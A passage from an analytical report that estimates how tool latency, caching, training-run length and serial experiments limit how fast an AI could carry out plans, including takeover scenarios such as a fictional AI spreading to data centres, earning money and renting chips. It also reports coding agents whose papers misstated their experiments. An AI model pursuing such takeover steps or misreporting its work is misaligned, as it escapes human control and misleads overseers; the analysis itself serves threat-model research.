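At those speeds, 10,000 calls in a row would take at least 11 hours, with the slowest 5% of calls taking up most of that time. An estimate based only on the median would be too low, at about 3.3 hours, because it leaves out the slow calls. An agent could save much of this time by giving up on slow pages, but it would then have to do without their contents.

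### Avoiding repeated work

Agents and their developers can shorten many waits without making the model faster, for example by storing results for reuse, which is called *caching*. Chang and colleagues studied 373,678 searches from a commercial AI search application and found that 27% of the distinct queries appeared more than once, making up 67% of all searches. In a test, caching saved 19% of the total search time. The searches came from many users, so a single agent doing something new would probably repeat itself less often.

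*The Promise and Reality of Continuous Integration Caching* (2026) found that build times fell significantly in only a third of software projects after they adopted caching. In 80% of the projects where times rose or didn't change significantly, developers had set up the cache once and never adjusted it. An AI could maintain its caches more carefully, so caching might help it more often. However, most of the build time went to running the project's own build and test commands, and storing downloaded packages does little to shorten those.

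An *incremental build* recompiles only the parts of a program that a change affects, which can reduce a long build to seconds after a small edit. But if the agent edits a file that most of the program uses, it may still have to wait for nearly the whole build.

Developers can also run only the tests that seem relevant to a change. *Anticipating Future Build Results with BuildPredictor* (2026) points out that this does not shorten the time spent compiling and finding the required packages. Other methods skip the build and predict whether it would succeed. This is useful when a mistake is easy to fix later, but if the agent has to know that the program works before it can continue, it still has to run the build.

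### Running calls in parallel

An agent can request several web pages at once if it already knows their addresses, but more often it has to read one page before it knows which to open next. *SPORK* reports that only 15–25% of tool calls on two benchmarks, one of research questions and one of coding tasks, could run in parallel with the call before them.

If calls take equally long, running those calls in parallel cuts the total wait by 15–25%, a speedup of at most about 1.3 times. The agents in the everyday logs from Zhu and colleagues seldom combined calls. They averaged 1.2 calls per turn, counting turns with none, and the median turn had one. A better planner might find more calls to combine, and many copies of an AI could work on separate tasks at the same time. Neither helps when a command depends on the result of the previous one.

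### Guessing ahead

An agent can also start a tool call before it has finished deciding to make it. *SPORK* does this by prompting the model to predict its next call while it is still reasoning. If the prediction is right, the result may be ready by the time the reasoning ends. According to *Speculate While You Reason* (2026), the prediction has to match the real call exactly, including details such as the search terms.

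*SPORK* shows how hard it is to predict a tool call early. At the start of its reasoning, Qwen3-32B could name the right tool for 98% of its calls on GAIA, but it got all the details right for only 7.6%. After 80% of the reasoning, it got them all right for 61%, but by then less reasoning was left to overlap with the wait. Across GAIA, the method reduced the median time per question from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds.

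Even if perfect guesses let every tool call run while the model was reasoning, BrowseComp tasks would finish at most 1.58 times faster, because tools took only 37% of the time. *ETA* (2026) notes that the largest part of the remaining time would be reasoning that continues after the tool's result has arrived. Faster models would shorten that reasoning, but they would also leave less reasoning time to overlap with tool calls.

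A very fast AI could save more time by guessing the result of a call before it returns. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes a design in which the model predicts what a tool will return and continues from that prediction. If the real result differs, the model discards that work and restarts from the real result. An agent that also sent its next commands based on these guesses could wait on many calls at once.

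Suppose an AI that thinks instantly has to run n checks in sequence, all equally long, and guesses each result correctly with probability q. It can start all the checks at once, using its guesses in place of the missing results. When the real results arrive, everything up to the first wrong guess is still valid, and the AI restarts from that point. The expected number of rounds of waiting is:

1 + (n − 1)(1 − q)

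With 100 checks and 90% accuracy, this takes about 11 rounds instead of 100. If each check takes 11 minutes, the total falls from 18 hours to 2. With 50% accuracy, it falls only to about 9 hours. The AI also needs enough computers to run up to 100 checks at once, and many of those runs will be wasted. The gain is smallest for the checks the AI needs most, because it learns the most from results that are hard to predict.

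Guessing ahead also requires a way to undo mistakes. *BunshinRL* (2026) runs predicted commands in a copy of the agent's files and returns to the earlier version if a prediction was wrong. This works for builds and tests on the AI's own computers, but restoring old files can't undo a sent message or a completed purchase. If either depends on an earlier result, the AI has to wait for that result or risk acting on a wrong guess.

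## How long one training run takes and what limits shortening it

Training a leading AI model takes about three months, while a full build of a large program can take hours. If a step in a takeover plan needs a new model, training it may be the plan's longest wait for computation.

Training consists of many small corrections. A computer runs the model on a *batch* of text and measures how badly it predicted each token, a number called the *loss*. It then works out which way to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly. One round of this is an *update*. The next correction has to start from the new weights, so the computer can't begin it until the current update has finished. The length of a run is therefore:

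run time = number of updates × time per update

The number of updates is the amount of training text divided by the batch size. Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million. That takes 937,500 updates, and at 5 seconds each the run lasts about 54 days.

*Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026) describes a much smaller run on two desktop machines. The run took 4,980 updates of 63.4 seconds each, or 3.7 days, and pauses to test the model brought the total to about four days. Large runs also lose time to broken hardware. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) cites the logbook of Meta's OPT model, whose engineers couldn't keep 128 machines training for more than a day or two at a time.

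Most of the work within an update can happen at the same time. Liu and colleagues give the example of a 96-layer model that trains on a passage of 32,768 tokens. It processes all the tokens together, so reading the passage takes 96 steps, one per layer. Writing a passage of the same length takes more than three million steps, because the model must go through all its layers again for each new token.

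### Larger batches

More chips can process a larger batch of training text in the same time. Each update to the weights relies on an estimate made from one batch. A larger batch gives a better estimate, so each update can safely move the weights further and training needs fewer updates. At first, doubling the batch halves the number of updates. Eventually the estimate is so accurate that enlarging the batch barely improves it.

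The *critical batch size* is the batch size at which the gain from larger batches starts to shrink. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the size at which training needs 20% more updates than it would if each doubling of the batch size halved the number of updates.

Adding chips doesn't change the number of updates if the batch size stays the same. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) trained the same model on 768 GPUs and on 256, dividing the work differently in each run. Both runs took 158,900 updates to process about a trillion tokens, and their losses differed by 0.16% on average.

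Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, discusses a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018. If B is the batch size and C the critical batch size, it amounts to:

updates = fewest possible updates × (1 + C/B)

tokens = fewest possible tokens × (1 + B/C)

Here C has a looser meaning than in Zhang and colleagues' definition. It is the batch size at which training takes twice the fewest possible updates and twice the fewest possible tokens. If C is 16 million in the invented example, and the company adds chips in proportion to the batch so that each update still takes 5 seconds, the results are:

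| Batch size | Chips | Updates | Length of run | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1× | 937,500 | 54 days | 15 trillion |
| 32 million | 2× | 703,000 | 41 days | 22.5 trillion |
| 64 million | 4× | 586,000 | 34 days | 37.5 trillion |
| 160 million | 10× | 516,000 | 30 days | 82.5 trillion |
| No limit | No limit | 469,000 | 27 days | No limit |

Ten times the chips shorten the run by less than half, and the company also needs over five times as much text.

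The formula is only a rough guide. Schaipp points out that it implies that the most efficient batch is a single token, which conflicts with experience of AdamW, a widely used *optimiser* (the rule that turns a correction into a change of weights). Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly. They took partly trained copies of two models, continued training each copy with different batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. This size was near zero at the start of training, grew quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. The usual indirect estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude.

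A developer can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them as training proceeds. When Merrill and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters (weights) this way, the run needed 43% fewer updates than the original and reached a slightly lower loss.

Training on more text also makes larger batches useful. Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of text and hardly depends on model size. Under Schaipp's law, the best batch size grows a little faster, so training on ten times as much text takes only about 2.7 times as many updates.

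For 15 trillion tokens, Schaipp's law gives a best batch size of about 19 million tokens. An earlier law from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Schaipp lists for comparison, gives about 100 million. With the larger batch and six times the chips, the 54-day run would take about 9 days. Both laws are based on much smaller runs, so neither number is reliable at this scale, and the possible speedup from more chips is uncertain by a factor of several.

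A better optimiser can lower the loss more with each update. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters reached a lower loss with Muon, a newer optimiser, than with AdamW after the same number of updates. However, *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) proves under standard assumptions that larger batches can reduce the number of updates only up to a point with Muon too.

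### The floor under each update

Chips can also shorten each update by sharing its work. They can divide the batch, the layers or the large multiplications inside each layer, but then they have to exchange results.

An update has a minimum length because the layers depend on one another. The computer works forward through the layers to make predictions, then backward to calculate the corrections. In the simplified model of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, each layer needs two multiplications in each direction, one after another. Each takes at least about 9 microseconds, including the time to exchange results between chips. For a model with 100 layers, the shortest possible update is:

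4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

At that speed, the 937,500 updates in the example would take about an hour instead of 54 days. But each update would have to run about 1,400 times faster, which would require at least 1,400 times as many chips. A company that began with 16,000 GPUs, about as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, would need more than 22 million.

Long before that point, the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data. When chips divide a multiplication into smaller pieces, the arithmetic in each piece shrinks faster than the data that must be moved. For example, halving the sides of two square grids of numbers cuts the arithmetic needed to multiply them by a factor of eight, but the data by only a factor of four. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that once data movement is the bottleneck, the share of each chip's capacity in use might typically fall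 in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of chips. Eight times as many chips would then finish an update only four times as fast.

A 2024 analysis used this model to estimate the largest run, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations), that could finish in three months. With the hardware of the time, efficiency would start to fall at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and a run above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP would be impossible with any number of chips. The largest run known then had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 3, which xAI released in 2025, used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a run would have to be nearly 60 times larger before efficiency started to fall.

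Research on batch size has raised that lower limit. Zhang and colleagues found that critical batch size grows with the amount of training text. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary by Epoch AI, where Erdil worked, repeats the calculation with this finding and raises the limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model puts it at 3 × 10³³ FLOP under DeepSeek's more optimistic batch-size law.

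Connections between chips have improved too. *Azure achieves record MLPerf training time for Llama 405B using 8,192-GPU cluster* (azinheidarshenas) reports that Microsoft's cloud service completed a standard training test in just over seven minutes. The GPUs kept 99.8% of their efficiency as the cluster and its workload grew together. The test stops when the model reaches a set score, so it isn't a full training run, which took Meta 89 days for the original model.

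A developer can also send less data. *Orth-Dion* (2026) describes an optimiser that does this and reports that it shortens updates when connections are slow, although the researchers deliberately chose GPUs with slow connections to make the difference visible. The delay before a message arrives is harder to reduce. Epoch AI found that this delay had improved less since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

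### How long runs take in practice

*Pretraining* creates a model from scratch, usually using a huge amount of text. Epoch AI lists pretraining times of 95 days for GPT-4 in 2023, 89 for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 90 for Grok 3 in 2025. Pretraining a smaller model isn't always quicker. LG's EXAONE 4.0, also from 2025, took 133 days with less than 1% of Grok 3's computation, presumably because LG used far fewer chips.

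*Reinforcement learning* usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts a batch of tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the computer updates the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest arrangement, the update can't start until the longest attempt in the batch finishes.

Suppose the longest attempt in each batch is 32,768 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second. Each update has to wait about 11 minutes for that attempt to finish, so 500 updates take nearly four days. More GPUs let the model make more attempts at once, but the longest attempt still takes about 11 minutes. If the tasks involve running programs or searching the web, waiting for those tools makes the attempts take longer. Developers can cut off long attempts, or start new ones before the weights are up to date, but either can make the training less effective.

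The length of these reinforcement learning runs depends partly on how fast the model being trained can write. At the 750 tokens a second of OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, the 500 updates would take about 6 hours. Whether a faster-thinking AI in a scenario could also finish a run sooner therefore depends on why it thinks faster. Faster chips would shorten the run if the model being trained could use them too, but the run would take as long as before if the AI simply needed fewer words to reach a decision.

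Recent runs with small models took less than a day. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (2026) reports 300 updates in 17.9 hours on four GPUs, or about 215 seconds per update. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters went through 5,000 updates in 17 to 19 hours, also on four GPUs. The number of updates alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a run takes. Harder tasks and larger models can take much longer. OpenAI Five, which learned to play a video game, trained for 296 days in 2018 and 2019.

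Fine-tuning on existing examples is usually quicker, because the model doesn't have to write its own attempts first. The same 4-billion-parameter model took about 1.5 hours to go through 9,000 examples three times. Preparing data, training and testing took 3 to 5 days in total for each model size, so the training run was a small part of the project.

### Why long runs stop paying

Epoch AI estimates, based on 38 models, that the length of training runs for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about 9 months aren't worthwhile, and that the trend will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029.

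The limit comes from the model by Sevilla and colleagues. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best AI it can get by a certain date. If it starts early, the chips have longer to run. If it starts later, it can use better chips and algorithms. When these improve at a continuous yearly rate g, a run of L years achieves an amount of useful computation proportional to:

L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year chips give 1.35 times as much computation per dollar and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The natural logarithms of those two numbers add up to a g of about 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

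The estimate depends heavily on how fast AI is improving. If AI researchers made algorithms improve ten times faster, as in some takeover scenarios, the formula would give a best length of about a month, because a longer run would be out of date before it ended. But the formula gives only the most economical length, and a company might not have enough chips to train a leading model in a month.

Sevilla and colleagues note that the model doesn't apply to a developer that rents a small part of the available chips. Such a developer does better to wait and then rent many chips for a short time. An AI that rents its computing power would have the same incentive, if it could find the chips.

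Developers don't seem to choose run lengths the way the model assumes. Across 95 past training runs, the average run used a GPU that had come out about two and a half years earlier and gave roughly half as much computation per dollar as the best one available. New GPUs also come out only every year or two, so delaying a three-month run usually doesn't give access to a better GPU. Longer runs got more computation per dollar, which suggests that many developers could have gained by training for longer.

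The limit may still be about right. The longest language model training run in Epoch AI's list, Falcon-180B's, took 180 days. Companies also have other reasons to keep runs short, such as avoiding the loss of customers and attention that comes with releasing a model late.

All these lengths are choices about cost, so they aren't minimum times. A company whose run took 90 days was willing to wait that long with the chips it had. With twice the chips, it could often have finished in a little over half the time, depending on batch size and the connections between chips. To estimate the shortest possible run, an analyst needs to know how many chips the AI could use.

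### What shortens a run

Better software can greatly shorten a run on the same hardware. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on a single machine with eight H100 GPUs. The model has to predict text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In May 2024, this took 45 minutes. Nearly a hundred records later, it took 39.9 seconds. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the time to 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than in May 2024.

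Most records since January 2025 cut training time by less than 3%. Brunborg's cut it by 83% by using the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which words tend to follow which phrases. The model receives the most likely next words from the table as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The method helps most with common phrases and repeated passages, so the lower loss may not make the model equally good at other tasks.

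A comparison by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), gives better evidence that such savings can produce a generally capable model. Karpathy compared training times using a combined score from 22 tests. GPT-2's original run took 168 hours on 32 of Google's chips. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model with a higher score in about 3 hours on eight H100s, partly by using improvements from the speedrun. His run was 55 times shorter, although some of the difference came from newer chips.

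Contests with other small models have had similar results. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter, 2026) reports that contributors cut the training time of a model for data tables from 74 minutes to 55 seconds. A trick that saves time on models this small may not work on one thousands of times larger.

In *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), the time to train a small model for databases and check whether it was good enough fell from 41 minutes to just over 5. Training took about 2 of those minutes, and checking took the other 3. Even instant training could therefore make the whole process only 1.7 times faster.

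AI agents can find such improvements, but so far this has taken a lot of time and computation. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents spent two weeks and about 10,000 runs on a version of the speedrun that counts updates instead of seconds. The better agent cut the number of updates by 2%, from 2,990, the best human result at the time, to 2,930. According to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a newer model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 after 8.7 days, though people had by then set a better record. A scenario in which an AI shortens its training run should therefore include the time it needs to find out how, which may itself take many runs.

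Faster chips shorten each update without changing the training method. Training a smaller model saves even more time. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. A model with a tenth of the parameters then needs a tenth of the text, and each token takes a tenth of the arithmetic, so the run needs a hundredth of the computation. If the same chips worked equally efficiently, a 54-day run would shrink to 13 hours. The smaller model would be less capable, however, and might not be good enough for the plan.

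Adapting an existing model usually saves the most time, because the developer doesn't have to repeat the pretraining. Clymer's story includes two speed gains that take a few weeks each. The first comes from a new architecture, which normally means training new weights from scratch. That would take about three months at the usual pace, so to finish in a few weeks U3 would need many more chips, a much more efficient method or a way to reuse its old weights. The second comes from U3 training on its own weaknesses. A few weeks is more plausible here, because this could be a shorter run that adapts the existing model.

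### Plans that need no training

Many digital steps don't need a training run. An AI that already has the necessary skills can start work at once, and copying it to another computer doesn't change its weights. Once Clymer's U3 has its new abilities, it can spread to other data centres and earn money without more training.

An AI can also learn something new from instructions or examples in the text it reads, without changing its weights. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) points out that this avoids training but can be slow to use, because the model has to process the examples again for each new case. This method suits a task the AI will do a few times, but if it will do the task millions of times, a few hours of fine-tuning may save time overall.

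An analyst should therefore include a training run only if the step depends on an ability that the AI doesn't have and can't get from instructions, examples or ordinary software. If a step is described only as the AI "improving itself", the wait could range from zero, if the improvement is better instructions, to several months, if it is a new leading model.

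## Research that needs many training runs in sequence

An AI trying to improve itself rarely knows in advance which data, training method or settings will work, so it has to try something and use the result to decide what to try next. A step such as "the AI trains a better version of itself" can therefore involve dozens of training runs, many of which can't start until an earlier one has finished.

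The length of such a chain is roughly:

research time = number of experiments in a row × (training + evaluation + thinking)

In the *Athanor* experiment, a typical reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation took 26 minutes. Fifty rounds of training and evaluation in a row would take just over four days, even if the AI needed no time to think. If it needed an hour of thought before each round, the total would be a little over six days. If it thought a hundred times faster, the total would fall back to just over four days.

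### Serial depth

The *serial depth* of a research project is the number of computations or experiments that must happen one after another because each depends on the previous one's result. Trammell (2026) uses this idea in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* to explain why even a huge number of AI researchers couldn't improve AI arbitrarily fast. More chips would let them run more experiments at the same time, but they would need better technology, such as faster chips, to finish a chain of dependent experiments sooner.

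Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, points out that even an AI with many chips generally couldn't avoid the chain of training runs by running every possible experiment at once. If each weight in a model of 10 trillion weights could take only two values, there would still be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

Much smaller problems also get out of hand. Suppose a project involves ten choices between two options, and the best option at each point depends on the earlier choices. The AI can settle one choice at a time, or test every combination of several choices together:

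| Choices settled per round | Rounds in a row | Runs per round | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Halving the length of the chain here takes no more runs in total, but it requires four machines instead of two. Doing all the runs at once takes about 50 times as many, and with twenty choices it would take more than a million.

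Extra machines help only when the AI is waiting for information. A run that continues training an earlier run's model can't start until that model exists, even if the AI already knows exactly what to do with it.

### Trammell's three cases

Economic models of automated research usually assume that more researchers always produce faster progress, though with diminishing returns. Trammell objects that two teams doing the same work produce little more than one, since a second copy of a discovery is nearly worthless. Progress therefore also depends on what Trammell calls *parallelization technology*, the tools and methods for dividing research among many workers and combining their results. One example is software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

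In this model, the amount of useful research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the research effort itself or the ability to use it in parallel. Suppose AI has taken over all AI research, and the usual models predict that progress will keep accelerating. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens to AI progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | It accelerates as the usual models predict |
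| Faster than AI technology overall, but more slowly than research effort grows | It still accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to support steady exponential growth | It may grow at a higher rate, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem to see when extra agents stop helping. Trammell still expects automated research to produce very rapid progress. AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can read one another's records.

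Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so Trammell doubts that a large team of identical AIs would explore as many ideas as a more varied one. Anyone proposing a scenario in which an AI has a million copies of itself should specify what the copies do differently and how many of their experiments can run at the same time.

### Four agents and 104 hours

Zhou and colleagues give the most detailed record of how AI agents spend their time on this kind of research. They used four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each controlling a machine with eight GPUs. The agents started with a 4-billion-parameter model that had only been through pretraining, and raised its average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3. The developer's own finished version of that model scored 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents didn't know about, their model scored 48.2 and the developer's 47.9.

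The agents waited for jobs during 87% of their combined session time of about 416 hours. They spent 15 hours, or 3.6%, reasoning. Running commands took another 5% or so. By Amdahl's law, instant reasoning would have made the work less than 4% faster:

1 / (1 − 0.036) = 1.037

Even that may be too high, because the agents did some of their reasoning while jobs were running. GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent for less than 1% of the available GPU hours. Faster reasoning could have recovered that time, but it couldn't have made the running jobs finish sooner.

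These percentages apply to an AI faster than Claude Opus 5.5, not to one faster than a person. If the agents reasoned 30 times faster than human researchers, four people would have needed about 113 hours each to do the same reasoning, which is longer than the whole project took. So replacing people with today's agents can save a lot of time even if making those agents faster saves very little.

Training used 54% of the available GPU hours, evaluation 22%, and generating text to train on 17%. About 7% of the total was wasted. In reinforcement learning, GPUs sat nearly idle for 155 GPU hours while the longest attempt in a batch finished, and jobs took about 90 GPU hours to start up. Better engineering could therefore have saved more time than instant reasoning.

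One agent's work between hours 10 and 22 shows why the chain was hard to shorten. Its first trained model scored 49.7, and the agent found that many of the wrong answers got stuck repeating themselves. It tried reinforcement learning, but stopped after 25 updates because the repetition hadn't improved. In training, the model chose words with some randomness and rarely got stuck, but in most of the tests it chose the most likely word each time. The agent then had the model generate a quarter of its practice answers the way it did in those tests. By hour 15, repeating answers in a small check had fallen from 86 to 18, and the model later scored 57.3 in a full evaluation.

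The agent needed the first failed run to learn what was wrong. A better researcher might have predicted the problem and skipped that run, but would still have had to train with the new method and test the result.

The final model came from at least eight training runs in sequence, each starting from a model that an earlier run had produced: one fine-tuning run, five rounds of reinforcement learning and at least two rounds of training on answers written by earlier models. Judging by the GPU time these stages used, the longest chain would take about 40 hours if each stage ran on one eight-GPU machine. An agent that knew the whole recipe in advance could therefore have finished about 2.6 times sooner, not counting evaluations. Knowing the recipe would have saved far more time than thinking instantly.

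How long this research takes also depends on how good the model needs to be. The agents' best score reached 60 within the first day and rose by about seven points over the other three. If the AI needs only a moderately better model, the research could take a quarter as long as if it needs the best model it can make.

The experiment also supports Trammell's concern about identical copies. Within the first hour, all four agents chose the same public dataset as their main source, and it made up 76–87% of the public data each used at first. None of them ran a controlled comparison with another source. One agent later trained a model on different data to add variety, but dropped it because it scored about 55 when the team's best was near 62. Teamwork still helped, because combining several agents' models raised the best score from 61.7 to 65.5.

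### Records from other research agents

*VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI agents a similar job. Each agent had eight A100 GPUs and 16 or 24 hours per task to improve a system built on a 9-billion-parameter model. On a task that involved using software tools, GPT-6-Astra spent 66% of its time waiting for training and grading, and Kimi-K3 spent 88%. Across all runs with usable records, which covered five tasks, the share ranged from 35% to 95%.

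If the agents had spent all the remaining time thinking, instant thought could have made these runs between 1.05 and 2.9 times faster. The true limits are probably lower, because the remaining time also includes preparing data and some training that the agents combined with other work. In the run with the 35% share, the activity records don't cover another 36% of the time. If the agent was waiting then too, the limit for that run falls from 2.9 to about 1.4.

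An agent can also save time by not doing the research properly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents come up with ideas, test them and write a total of 117 papers. All three spent most of their time on the experiment stage, which includes writing code as well as running it. The whole process took Claude Code 13.0 hours, Codex 6.8 hours and Kimi Code 4.1 hours. But in 77% of Kimi Code's papers, the reported results or methods didn't match the actual experiments, compared with 31% for Claude Code and 5% for Codex. A short research time is therefore weak evidence that an agent has found a way around the waits, because it may have left out experiments it needed.

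The researchers also repeated some of the work with Codex on faster GPUs, but the papers' average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. They concluded that the agent was limited by poor experimental design rather than a lack of computing power.

Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week programme is an extreme case of serial research, because they allowed their agent only one experiment at a time so that they would know exactly which change had caused each result. The agent completed about 130 runs of at least five minutes. At the median time of 2.5 hours each, these would have taken less than two weeks in total. Some runs took much longer, which explains part of the other eight weeks, and waiting in the queue for a shared computer could explain more.

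That programme didn't have to run so many experiments in sequence. A single early change produced roughly 80% of the total accuracy gain on one set of images, and dozens of later experiments achieved little. Progress picked up again around the time the agent gained access to published research, though other parts of the setup changed at the same time. An agent that ran several experiments at once, or had read published research from the start, might have finished much sooner without thinking any faster.

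### Research that is mostly thinking

A long series of experiments can sometimes be done without much waiting. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, an AI model acting as the researcher improved the instructions, feedback and helper programs it gave to another model. It never changed the other model's weights, so no experiment needed a training run.

The two models' thinking took up nearly all of the time, but the work was still serial. In one project, the agent ran 18 tests in a row and used each result to decide what to change next. If both models ran a hundred times faster, nearly all of that time would shrink by the same factor. To estimate how long a series of experiments would take, an analyst therefore has to know what each experiment involves as well as how many there are.

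An AI might avoid training altogether by rewriting its own instructions and tools, but the gains may be smaller. Peng and colleagues compared Kimi-K3 runs in which the agent could change different parts of the system. When it could edit only the harness around the model, the score on a software-engineering test rose from 32.9% to 38.0%. With training allowed, the score reached 51.7%. On a test of command-line work, changing only the harness left the score at 8.9%, while changing the data, training and harness raised it to 22.4%.

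These results come from single runs with a fairly small model that had only been pretrained, so training had a lot of room to help. A highly capable AI may gain less from further training and more from better tools. If the rapid self-improvement in a scenario comes from better instructions or tools, an analyst can assume a short wait, but should also check whether such changes could produce the ability the plan needs.

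### Better judgement removes some experiments

The time records show that faster reasoning would help little if the agents ran the same experiments. A better researcher would run different experiments, so the records don't measure the benefit of better reasoning.

*ComputeWise* measures how much GPU time agents waste when they already have a clear question to answer. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to find out which of nine optimisers trained a model quickly enough and well enough to replace an existing one. Eight of the nine failed in ways that showed up within the first half hour, but the agent let all 50 possible training runs finish. It got the right answer after 19.0 hours, with the GPUs busy 93% of the time, whereas a careful schedule takes 4.0 hours.

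Across the nine tasks in the test, the agents spent 52% of their GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unnecessary work, and the GPUs were idle for the other 26%. Telling the agents to hurry or to keep every GPU busy didn't solve the problem. When told to keep the GPUs busy, they did more unnecessary work.

Planning removed more than 80% of the extra time across five models. The researchers had agents write down which early results would make other runs unnecessary, and a program then started and stopped jobs according to that plan. In one run, a helper agent rejected a candidate seven seconds after seeing a key result, which let the program cancel an evaluation that would have taken 8.1 hours. The task took 4.5 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for one of the same model's attempts without the plan.

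Seven seconds spent deciding which result to wait for thus saved hours of waiting. Thinking took up so little of the total time that doing it in a tenth of a second would have made almost no difference.

The test kept only wasteful tasks, so the 52% figure doesn't mean that perfect planning would halve the length of AI research. The test also used simulated GPUs that replayed recorded runs, and some of the ideal schedules relied on information the agents didn't have, such as how long each job would take. Even so, the typical run took only 1.44 times as long as the ideal schedule. Better planning would usually save about a third of the time or less on questions like these, where the possible experiments are known in advance.

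Open-ended research leaves more room for improvement, because the AI also has to think of the right experiments. Peng and colleagues describe an agent that fixed a mistake in how its system ran Python code. The fix raised the number of software problems solved from 45 to 55 out of 150, without another training run. Training on more data then left the score about the same, at 54, and training for a second pass through that data raised it to 68. An agent that had spotted the Python mistake at the start and gone straight to the longer training might have needed one main training run instead of three.

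Simple errors can also waste whole runs. On the command-line task, GPT-5.6-Sol tried three times to continue training an existing model, but a wrong file path meant each run began with random weights. The model from the third run solved none of its 50 test problems. With the path corrected and everything else the same, the trained model solved 12. A more careful AI would have avoided the failed runs, and a quick check before training could have caught the error.

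However good its judgement, the AI still has to run some experiments because some results are hard to predict. It also has to carry out any training that produces the final model, even if it knows exactly how that training will turn out.

### From small models to leading ones

Nearly all this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the runs were short enough for an agent to fit dozens into a few days. Research on a leading model could involve much longer waits. The number of experiments that can follow one another in two weeks, assuming instant thought, depends heavily on how long each one takes:

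| Length of each experiment, with evaluation | Experiments in a row in two weeks |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 168 |
| 12 hours | 28 |
| 3 days | 4 |
| 90 days | None |

Companies can test ideas on small models first and do full-sized training runs only for the best ones. A large company also has enough GPUs to run many small experiments at once, which the four *Athanor* agents could do only to a limited extent. The company's research could therefore be less serial than theirs.

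But small experiments can mislead. Safdar and Saadeldin found that some of their agent's decisions on small models didn't carry over well to larger problems. An AI may therefore need a few longer runs to check its ideas before it commits to the final one. Its early research might consist of hundreds of two-hour experiments, with most of the waiting coming from three or four long runs at the end.

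Research on leading models may also need more thought per experiment. If a team thinks for a week before each one-day run, thinking takes up seven-eighths of the time, and faster thinking could make the work up to eight times faster. The 3.6% figure is for agents that had good tools, a fixed set of tests and well-known methods to combine, so it would be a poor guide to research where the hard part is coming up with a new idea.

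### Whether the slowest part sets the pace

Steve Newman argues in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that AI research will come to be limited by the part of the work that speeds up least. The records of today's agents fit this argument well, because the agents' own work already takes so little time that most of the elapsed time is spent waiting.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who have studied rapid AI progress, dispute the assumption that the slowest steps would take as long as before. More efficient training methods let a company reach the same result with less computation, which shortens its training runs and experiments. Amdahl's law still holds at any given moment, but the waiting times in its formula shrink as research advances.

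Small models provide some support for this. In the NanoGPT speedrun, training time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 6.7 seconds in Brunborg's record of October 2026. Leading companies have mostly used their efficiency gains to train better models rather than to shorten training, and their longest runs have become longer since 2020. An AI that needed results quickly could use the gains to shorten its runs instead.

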